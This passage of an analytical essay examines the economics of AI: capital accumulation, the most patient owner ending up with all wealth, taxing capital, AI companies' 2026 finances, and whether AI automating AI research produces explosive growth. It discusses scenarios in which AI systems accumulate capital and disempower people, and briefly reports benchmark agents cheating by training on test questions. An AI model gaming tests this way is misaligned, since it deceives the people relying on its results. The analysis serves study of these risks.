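In the second economy in the table, capital wears out at 30% a year instead of 5%, so it shrinks from 100 units to 50 and then stays there. Workers receive two thirds of all income, even though machines could do every job. To grow without limit, the economy would have to save more than 60% of its output or build machines that each produced three times as much.

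However, the calculation above makes growth look harder than it is, because it treats the whole 30% loss as machines that stop working. Some of that loss is obsolescence. A three-year-old chip may have lost most of its resale value because new chips are better, but it still runs, and the better chips let the same money buy more computing power. The hurdle applies in full only to the part of the loss that comes from physical wear.

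AI dominance also doesn't require workers' share of income to fall to zero. If 80% of income went to capital and AI systems controlled most of the capital, those systems would decide how most resources are used. Albrecht's argument is more relevant to whether people would still have some income.

### The most patient owner

The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by predicting that, if people differ in patience, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In 1980 Robert Becker proved a version of this for an economy that has stopped changing. Mitra and Sorger proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) that the economy must also reach that state, with the single most patient household owning all the capital after some finite time.

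Suppose one household saves whenever capital earns more than 2% a year after depreciation, while another saves only if it earns at least 4%. When capital is scarce, it earns more than 4%, and both households save. Their savings make capital more plentiful, so the return falls. Once the return is below 4%, the less patient household starts to spend its wealth, but the other keeps saving until the return reaches 2%. Eventually the patient household owns all the capital, and the other spends exactly its wages.

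In this model, everyone earns wages because production always needs labour. If machines could replace workers, the return might never fall. If it stayed at 10%, for example, the two households' wealth would grow by 8% and 6% a year under a common assumption about preferences. The less patient household would keep getting richer, but its share of their combined wealth would approach zero.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Households live forever, their patience never changes, they foresee all future prices, and they earn the same return. They can't borrow, and they pay no taxes. Relaxing these assumptions can change who ends up with the capital:

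- Mitra and Sorger note that if households make decisions at intervals, say once a year, instead of continuously, the economy may never settle down. In one example the impatient households repeatedly run out of capital and build it up again, so their wealth never settles at zero.
- *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) lets patience vary and lets people respond to each other's decisions. Several of them then keep capital in the long run.
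- Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers who arrive with no wealth. Depending on the economy, the most patient may still own everything, or others may hold some too.

A progressive tax can have a similar effect. If capital earns 5%, a 60% tax on the patient household's return and a 20% tax on the other's leave them with 2% and 4%. Each then earns just enough to be willing to keep its wealth, so neither has a reason to save more or to spend what it has.

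AI systems may be more patient investors than people, since they don't retire or die of old age and have no need to spend money on pleasure. Trammell and Patel suggest that an AI system might commit more easily than a person to a plan such as reinvesting almost everything for a century. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, repeats a well-known claim from AI theory that a sufficiently intelligent system would accumulate resources whatever its final goal, because resources help with nearly any goal.

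But AI systems have large running costs. They need electricity, and their chips need replacing every few years, whereas a rich person can live on a tiny fraction of their income. A system could also spend its income instead of reinvesting it, because its goal has a deadline or requires spending. An AI system that manages someone else's money will save as much as the owner tells it to.

Selection might matter more than how patient the typical AI system is. If a thousand AI systems controlled their own money and only ten reinvested nearly all of it, those ten would eventually hold most of what the thousand owned. The same would be true of a thousand people with AI investment managers. Ramsey's result gives a reason to expect savers to end up with most of the wealth, but we can't infer from it whether the savers will be AI systems.

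### An economy of people and machines

Standard economics treats people and machines differently. People are agents who consume, and machines are objects in which people invest. Korinek describes both in the same way. A person absorbs food and housing, a machine absorbs electricity and spare parts, and each supplies work in return. The amount of each, N, changes according to how much of the economy's output, x, each unit of it receives:

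N next year = G(x)·N this year

That group grows if G is above 1 and shrinks if G is below 1. The equation applies whether or not the machines are conscious or want anything.

Korinek also reinterprets the American national accounts for 2018 by treating consumption as spending absorbed by people and investment as spending absorbed by machines. On this view, people absorbed 68% of domestic spending and machines 18%, with government accounting for the rest. Official investment figures include new houses, which inflates the mach
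share. Firms also record much of their spending on software and computing as an ordinary business expense, which may make the share look smaller than it is.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, asks when machines let an economy support more people. In the model, people and machines do the same work and share a fixed amount of land. When half of all income goes to land, machines help only if they produce more than twice as much per unit of upkeep as people do. Otherwise, an extra machine adds less to output than it uses up.

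With productive enough machines, the outcome depends on who receives the income from land. If people receive all of it, the machines get only their upkeep, a situation Korinek describes as "emancipated but broke". If machines receive some of it, they can multiply and bid for more of the land. When their productivity keeps rising, the number of people eventually falls towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

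1. AI systems own nothing beyond what they need to keep running.
2. AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that people need.
3. AI systems need some good that only people can help to make.

Law and politics could directly maintain only the first of these. The second looks unlikely if both need land and energy, and full automation would end the third. But the result also assumes that population responds to income, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. People with pensions or other guaranteed incomes would not die out even if their work were worth little.

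Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, concludes that an automated economy could work without any people in it, because machines' needs also create demand. A robot factory can buy metal from an automated mine, which buys robots from the factory and power from an automated solar farm. Korinek therefore calls it a fallacy to object, as many do, that an economy needs human customers and that AI-run firms would ruin themselves by making people poor.

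Human customers are therefore not logically necessary, but current AI companies still depend on them. A chatbot company whose subscribers lost their wages would lose revenue, and investors who expected this might stop paying for data centres. An economy could go through a severe slump before it was able to run without people. Some person or AI system would also need a reason to keep the mine and the factory trading when no person benefited.

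### From capital's share to AI's share

None of this yet gives AI systems any power. In the last row of the table, 94% of income goes to capital and 6% to wages. If people own all the machines, they receive all of that income, and only those who own few machines lose out. A firm that uses its profits to buy more AI enriches its shareholders.

Reinvestment can lead to AI dominance only if AI systems own assets or make decisions that the owners of capital can't reverse. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI systems operate through a new type of corporation, the "A-corp", which could accumulate its own resources. The paper acknowledges that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but argues that without them the gains may go to a few AI companies. It adds that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate and tax A-corps.

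AI systems that owned a small share of capital could come to own most of it if their capital kept growing faster than that of human owners, like the AI-run firms that started with 1% of an economy's capital and eventually overtook all the others. If both grew at the same rate, the AI share would never rise. The starting share and the difference in growth rates both depend on the law, and the process could begin even if only a few legal systems allowed AI ownership.

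Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that it overlooks this outcome. Kulveit expects human owners to end up with almost no capital, partly because AI systems would understand new kinds of capital better than human investors could. Trammell and Patel also assume that courts will keep protecting the property of people who contribute nothing to production, even against AI systems that contribute nearly everything. Their argument is strong if that assumption holds, but it is about which people become rich, not whether people stay in control of what they own.

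### Taxing capital and what it costs

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would slow growth. In the first economy in the table, where machines need workers, if a tax reduced saving from 20% of output to 16%, the loss would eventually level off at 20% of output. In the second, the same fall in saving would cut long-run growth from 5% a year to 3%, so capital would grow about 4-fold in fifty years instead of about 11-fold.

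Albrecht argues that workers would pay much of a tax on capital income for as long as production still needs them. If savers insist on keeping a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax requires capital to earn 5% before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax reduces the amount of capital. In Albrecht's view, the conditions that make capital accumulate fastest also make taxing it least useful to workers.

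This leaves out what governments do with the revenue. They could give it to workers, who might gain more from the payments than they lost in wages. Once wages are a few per cent of all income, a further fall hardly matters, and people without capital depend on payments of some kind.

Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel estimate that if investors earn 5% a year and send all their new investment to the lower-tax of two countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If they earn 100% a year, it would take at most a year. Investors could also build robot factories in places with few people or skills, so a low-tax country might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

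A flat tax on consumption would avoid most of the damage to growth because it does not penalise saving, but it would do nothing to stop the ownership of capital from becoming more concentrated. An AI-run company that reinvested all its income would consume nothing, so it would owe no tax while it grew. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad to escape a tax, but they currently earn only about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel also suggest heavier taxes on large inheritances, which would not limit an owner that never dies, and a minimum amount that the rich must spend each year.

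*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic about taxing AI-run corporations, since an AI system with no interest in leisure might work just as hard after tax. But the tax still slows growth, because the corporation can't spend that money on more machines. If the aim is to keep AI systems from gaining a larger share, slower growth is how the tax achieves it.

### The loop in 2026

AI companies' income has grown faster in 2026 than their suppliers' spending. You and Bye put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's alone at about $81 billion by the end of October. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gives about $70 billion for OpenAI. These figures extrapolate a recent month's sales to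 a full year. Anthropic's recorded revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, including $17 billion in the third quarter.

Four companies pay for much of the construction. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of about $150 billion would cover about 20% of that, up from about 5% in January. This is only a rough measure of how far AI pays for itself, because other companies also earn money from AI and the four spend some of their budgets on other things.

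Most of the money comes from the four companies' existing businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software, but those businesses no longer earn quite enough to cover the spending. CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026), a Chinese investor report, finds that the four companies' cash spending on investment more than doubled in a year, while the cash from their operations rose by 10.4%. In the quarter, they spent about $25 billion more than their operations brought in, which is about 12% of Fitzgerald's total. Their operations therefore paid for roughly seven eighths of the investment, and savings or outside money paid for the rest. CFi.CN and Fitzgerald may count investment slightly differently.

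Investors can therefore slow the loop. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it announced strong earnings and higher planned spending. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Meta was selling $35 billion of new stock a few days later, and that Amazon's cloud business had sold its capacity into 2028. Supply is also a constraint. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

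Anthropic's position is different. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this loss comes mostly from accounting, because the company had to revalue notes that convert into shares when its shares became more valuable. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion.

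So far, Anthropic has paid for most of its growth from revenue, but it has committed to spend far more. EconoTimes reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year and about half of the total due by the end of 2030. The first year's payments would take 87% of revenue at the October rate, before salaries or any other costs. Payments through 2030 average over $100 billion a year, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep funding it. Anthropic must pay for capacity under some contracts even if it doesn't need it, so a fall in demand would cause large losses.

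People still make the main decisions in this loop. Customers choose whether to pay, directors approve budgets, and investors can refuse to buy more shares. But the people in charge are becoming harder to overrule. Phillips notes that Meta is creating a class of shares that would raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, and Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to let Anthropic's founders run it indefinitely. In 2026, reinvesting AI income is concentrating power among owners and founders, while it has mainly made AI systems more numerous and capable.

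The money also pays for research that could make each later dollar buy more. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

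## AI that speeds up AI research

A company can run more AI systems by buying more chips. It can also use research to get more out of the chips it already has, because better algorithms, training data and methods let the same hardware run more copies of an AI system, or a more capable one. Researchers call this software progress, and it has been rapid. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

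People have done most AI research so far. If AI systems did it instead, better software would supply more researchers, who would improve the software further. This loop could run much faster than the one that depends on profits and construction, because a new model can start work on its successor almost as soon as it is ready, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. Whether the loop would also speed up from one round to the next depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

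### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same job needs half as much compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may try the same idea, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62%.

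The parameter β measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. At β = 0.5, a team of fixed size improves its software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is four times as efficient. For any β above zero, a fixed number of human researchers makes ever slower percentage progress. Fields from agriculture to computer chips have kept up their pace only by employing many more researchers.

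Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. More efficient software lets the same compute run more of them:

L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8 and growth slows down, even though AI does all the work and keeps improving itself.

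Published estimates are easy to misread because researchers use the letter r for two quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Others use it for the ratio λ/β, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Both equal 1 at the same tipping point, but they generally differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3.

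Ord also points out that this equation models growth in the number of equally able AI researchers that can run on the same chips, not growth in their intelligence. AI systems could also make their successors smarter, so the equation may understate how fast AI would progress.

### Why an explosion doesn't have to follow

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple example that shows what this leaves out. One AI system takes up all the available chips and writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two such systems. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and what happens if it takes only one and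 a half times as many:

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (3 times as many) | Time | Papers needed (1.5 times as many) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

In both cases machines keep producing better machines, as Good imagined. But progress slows if the number of papers more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles. On the right-hand side of the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

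Progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation initially lets AI software double in one month. If the ratio λ/β is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If the ratio is 3, those doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Automation would therefore bring a jump in speed even if the feedback loop then weakened. The ratio determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached the level of top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, while the leading companies employ thousands.

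### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate the ratio before AI takes over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the ratio would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
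| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They then adjusted the ratio upward twice. Including the improvements developers make after the main training run might double it, and including new capabilities, most of which the efficiency figures leave out, might double it again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4.

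The evidence for a ratio above 1 is weaker than the table suggests. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They call the figure for algorithms in general very rough, because it divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. The upward adjustments also rest largely on judgement.

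Research effort is hard to measure too. For image recognition, Epoch AI counted the people who had published papers in the field, regardless of how good they were. Several of the estimates cover training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run trained models. Compute also grew throughout the period, so some of the progress may have come from larger experiments rather than more researchers.

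Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. These estimates also use historical data, so they have similar weaknesses.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a chance of about 60% that AI would make at least three years of progress in a single year, and about 20% that it would make at least ten. However, they assumed a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at all, and an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. Less favourable assumptions would give much lower probabilities.

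### How strong the loop is now

The loop can sustain itself before AI replaces every researcher. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities to estimate the loop's strength under present conditions, where people still do much of the work.

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort includes staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Effort must therefore rise by about 1% for every 1% gain in efficiency, or the percentage growth in efficiency slows.

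The next elasticity connects efficiency to capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Models trained with more compute score higher, and the pattern implies that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Treating the exponential of the index as the level of capability gives an elasticity of 6.5.

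The remaining elasticity is the effect of capability on research effort. There is almost no direct evidence about it, but it is possible to work out how large it would have to be for the loop to reach a strength of 1:

1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

A 1% gain in efficiency would add 0.065 index points. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, that gain would raise effort by 1%, just enough to keep progress steady without more people or chips. If the effect were larger, AI progress would accelerate on its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

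The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

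These figures give a loop strength of about 0.56. A loop with a strength below 1 still amplifies progress from other sources. In this model, 1% more outside research input would eventually raise efficiency by about 2.3% instead of 1%, because AI adds to each improvement. AI could therefore be speeding up research a great deal while progress still depends on a growing supply of people and chips.

### What could change the result

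The fourfold gain is very likely too high. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its sample size and the wording and level of detail of its questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. Technical workers METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

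The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. Ho estimated in 2026 that software efficiency improves tenfold a year if one counts every stage of development. But effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had risen 100-fold in six months. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, though its tenfold growth in research effort is only an illustration.

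| Efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows each year by | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 32% |

In the middle row, the 9% from Anthropic's survey would be above the threshold, but a twofold productivity gain would fall short in every row. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but this conclusion depends on estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

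Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect without asking staff. Research from 2023 implies that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of a model. The effect on research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running them to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would not quite be enough. AI companies don't publish this share, although they could without revealing technical secrets.

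Each index point has probably been raising researchers' productivity by more over time. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, whereas the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely helped them. An average over 16 points hides such changes. If, for example, the first eight points made Anthropic's staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the later points would be worth about 14% each, which is nearly the threshold. Chan and colleagues also think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

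But the index may not be suited to such comparisons. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. If a point at the top of the index represents more improvement than a point lower down, part of the apparent rise comes from the scale.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

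The calculation treats capability as a single quantity, but AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value more generally. The loop can continue even if only the narrow capabilities improve.

AI could improve faster at some tasks than others because it learns fastest where it can quickly check its answers. A coding agent can change a training program and find out within hours whether it runs faster, while someone who changes how a hospital trains its nurses may wait years for a clear result. Rapid progress might therefore produce AI that is far better than people at mathematics, software and algorithms but only slightly better at running a hospital.

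AI of this kind would earn its developer less than its test scores suggested, which would weaken the link between capability and resources in the argument for AI dominance. It could still be dangerous, because breaking into computers is also a software task. The gap between scores and income might also close, since a system working only to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help them with almost everything.

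Progress could also be uneven within AI research. If training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only halve the total. Some programs also have little room for improvement, since one that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up for a time and then slows once AI has made most of the improvements it is good at.

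### How long each round takes

The research equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Developers design, train and test a model before using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth could, even in theory, become infinite by a particular date.

Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the level of the one before. Starting from 2, the level rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 over two years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite at every date. The same is true of any growth law whose steps have a minimum length, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. By contrast, the continuous version of the growth law reaches infinity in finite time for every p above 1.

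Now suppose that each generation takes half as long as the last, so the first takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into one year, so the level would pass every limit within that year even if each generation added only one unit. The generation time has to shrink quickly, though. If the generations took six months, then a half, a third and a quarter of six months, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and the level would never become infinite.

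Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but such changes soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI shortens generation times, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

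This also makes early data hard to interpret. If a measure of AI rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating, but the measure would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued. Whether growth would reach infinity hardly matters for the balance of power, because a rival that stays a fixed time behind falls further behind in capability either way.

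In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats AI progress like an epidemic and similarly concludes that the length of the cycle limits how fast it can go. An infection spreads if each case leads to more than one new case, and an improvement in AI sets off further growth if it leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation. If each leads to 1.5, and a generation takes six months, the gains can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months. More researchers and chips can bring progress closer to that speed but not past it.

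Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself, since it may come from more staff and more compute. Slow progress doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop, because one just above the threshold would take a long time to show. Burtsev also finds that a group of companies can pass the threshold when none of them does so alone. Suppose there are only two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, but anyone who looked at the companies separately would miss the acceleration.

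### What AI contributed in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' own research departments. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company had also met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

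OpenAI's researchers use these agents to write code and run experiments, often several at a time, but the agents' abilities are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that in developers' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

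Chan and colleagues also report fast changes at Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison in which Anthropic tested whether Claude or a human researcher made better decisions about what to do next in a project:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
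| Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |

All these figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure activity more than progress. An agent can spend a day on an experiment that nobody would have paid a person to run. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so AI's share of the work could rise just because staff have learned what agents are good at. In a July report on measuring AI's contribution, METR (2026) warned that companies are more likely to publicise successes, which makes such results hard to generalise.

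Independent tests of ability avoid some of these problems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord describes recent growth in time horizons as exponential, or perhaps faster. But in August 2026 the longest tasks in the test took people only about 16 hours, and METR did not consider the test reliable for longer tasks. METR has since reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

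METR's time-horizon tasks also cover only a fairly narrow range of professional computer work. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at such tasks. The model might still be unable to come up with a new idea or keep learning on the job.

Tests closer to real AI research have given less impressive results. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes an early 2026 benchmark in which agents had to train small language models to do better on standard tests. The best agent's models scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% before the extra training and 51.1% for versions trained by professional teams. An agent from September 2025 had reached only 9.9%, so the gap was closing fast. Some agents also cheated, for example by training their models on the test questions.

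It is less clear which parts of research AI does badly. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's research ideas got high ratings compared with people's, and another, by Trehan and Chopra, that found weaknesses in both judging what to try and carrying it out. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. One accepted paper is weak evidence, though, unless we know how many of the system's other papers reviewers would have rejected.

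If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. Faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons would fit this, but developers have also been hiring more people and using more compute, and METR cautions that one has to subtract the effects of both before attributing faster growth to AI. This evidence also lags, because an improvement in research shows up only after a developer has used it to build a better model.

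Heavy use of AI in AI research doesn't necessarily produce a visible speed-up. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports using AI to some degree in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. Yet Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

One possible reason AI's help has not visibly accelerated progress is that ideas are getting harder to find. Research effort then has to keep growing just to maintain a steady pace, and AI may have supplied some of that growth. If so, progress would have slowed without AI.

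## Linked feedback loops and bottlenecks

The loop in which AI improves its own software seems to have a strength of about 0.56, too weak to speed up without more people or chips. But AI can also help engineers design better chips, and it can help other businesses produce more, which pays for more chips. These loops feed one another, so several that would fade alone might accelerate together. But because they also depend on each other's inputs, a shortage of one input could hold them all back.

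### Two fields that help each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how strong the links between loops have to be. In the simplest case there are two fields of research, say software and hardware, with levels S and H:

growth rate of S = k_S·H^a / S^β_S

growth rate of H = k_H·S^b / H^β_H

Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in that field, as in the research equation for software alone. The exponents a and b measure spillovers, meaning how much progress in one field speeds up research in the other. If H stayed fixed, software would grow by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, and the same is true of hardware if S stayed fixed. But together they grow explosively, at an ever-rising percentage rate, if

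a·b > β_S·β_H

Suppose that β_S is 1, β_H is 0.2, and both spillovers are 0.6. Chips that are 1% better then make up for the extra difficulty of improving software by 0.6%. That software in turn makes up for the extra difficulty of improving chips by 0.6 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.8%. The loop turns a 1% improvement in chips into a 1.8% improvement, so growth accelerates. If both spillovers were 0.4, the second improvement would be only 0.8%, and growth would slow down.

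### The combined condition

In a whole economy, the loops meet in the total amount of work that AI systems can do, or AI labour. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

Each f is the fraction of workers' tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

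We can see where the terms come from by following what happens when AI labour rises by 1%:

- Software research gets f_S% more effort. This is enough to sustain f_S/β_S% better software, which lets the same chips do that much more work.
- Hardware research gets f_H% more effort, which sustains f_H/β_H% better chips.
- Other research improves technology in the rest of the economy by f_A/β_A%. Output rises by more than this, because some of the extra income pays for more buildings and machines. If α is a third, dividing by 1−α makes the effect one and a half times as large.
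- Production rises by f_Y% once ordinary capital has caught up.

The last two effects raise income, part of which buys more chips. The four effects add up to the further increase in AI labour. If that increase is more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

For example, if AI does 40% of the tasks in software research and 10% everywhere else, with β values of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research, the four terms are about 0.10 for production, 0.40 for software, 0.50 for hardware and 0.05 for other research. None is close to 1, but they add up to 1.05.

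With the same values, explosive growth would require AI to take over about 13% of tasks if it spread evenly through the economy, 17% if it automated only software and hardware research, and 20% if it automated only hardware research. Software research alone would reach exactly 1 at full automation, which gives steady exponential growth instead.

Growth also rises steeply before the loop total reaches the threshold. A total of 0.5 doubles the effect of any outside source of growth, and a total of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of all tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

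According to the column, output just above the threshold might take many decades to run away. In one simulation, though, the equations reach infinity within six years. The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, leaves out bottlenecks, and assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, which gives a loop total of about 1.3. It is useful mainly for showing how much a little automation elsewhere adds to full automation of software research. It doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all of that research.

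### Where the values of β come from

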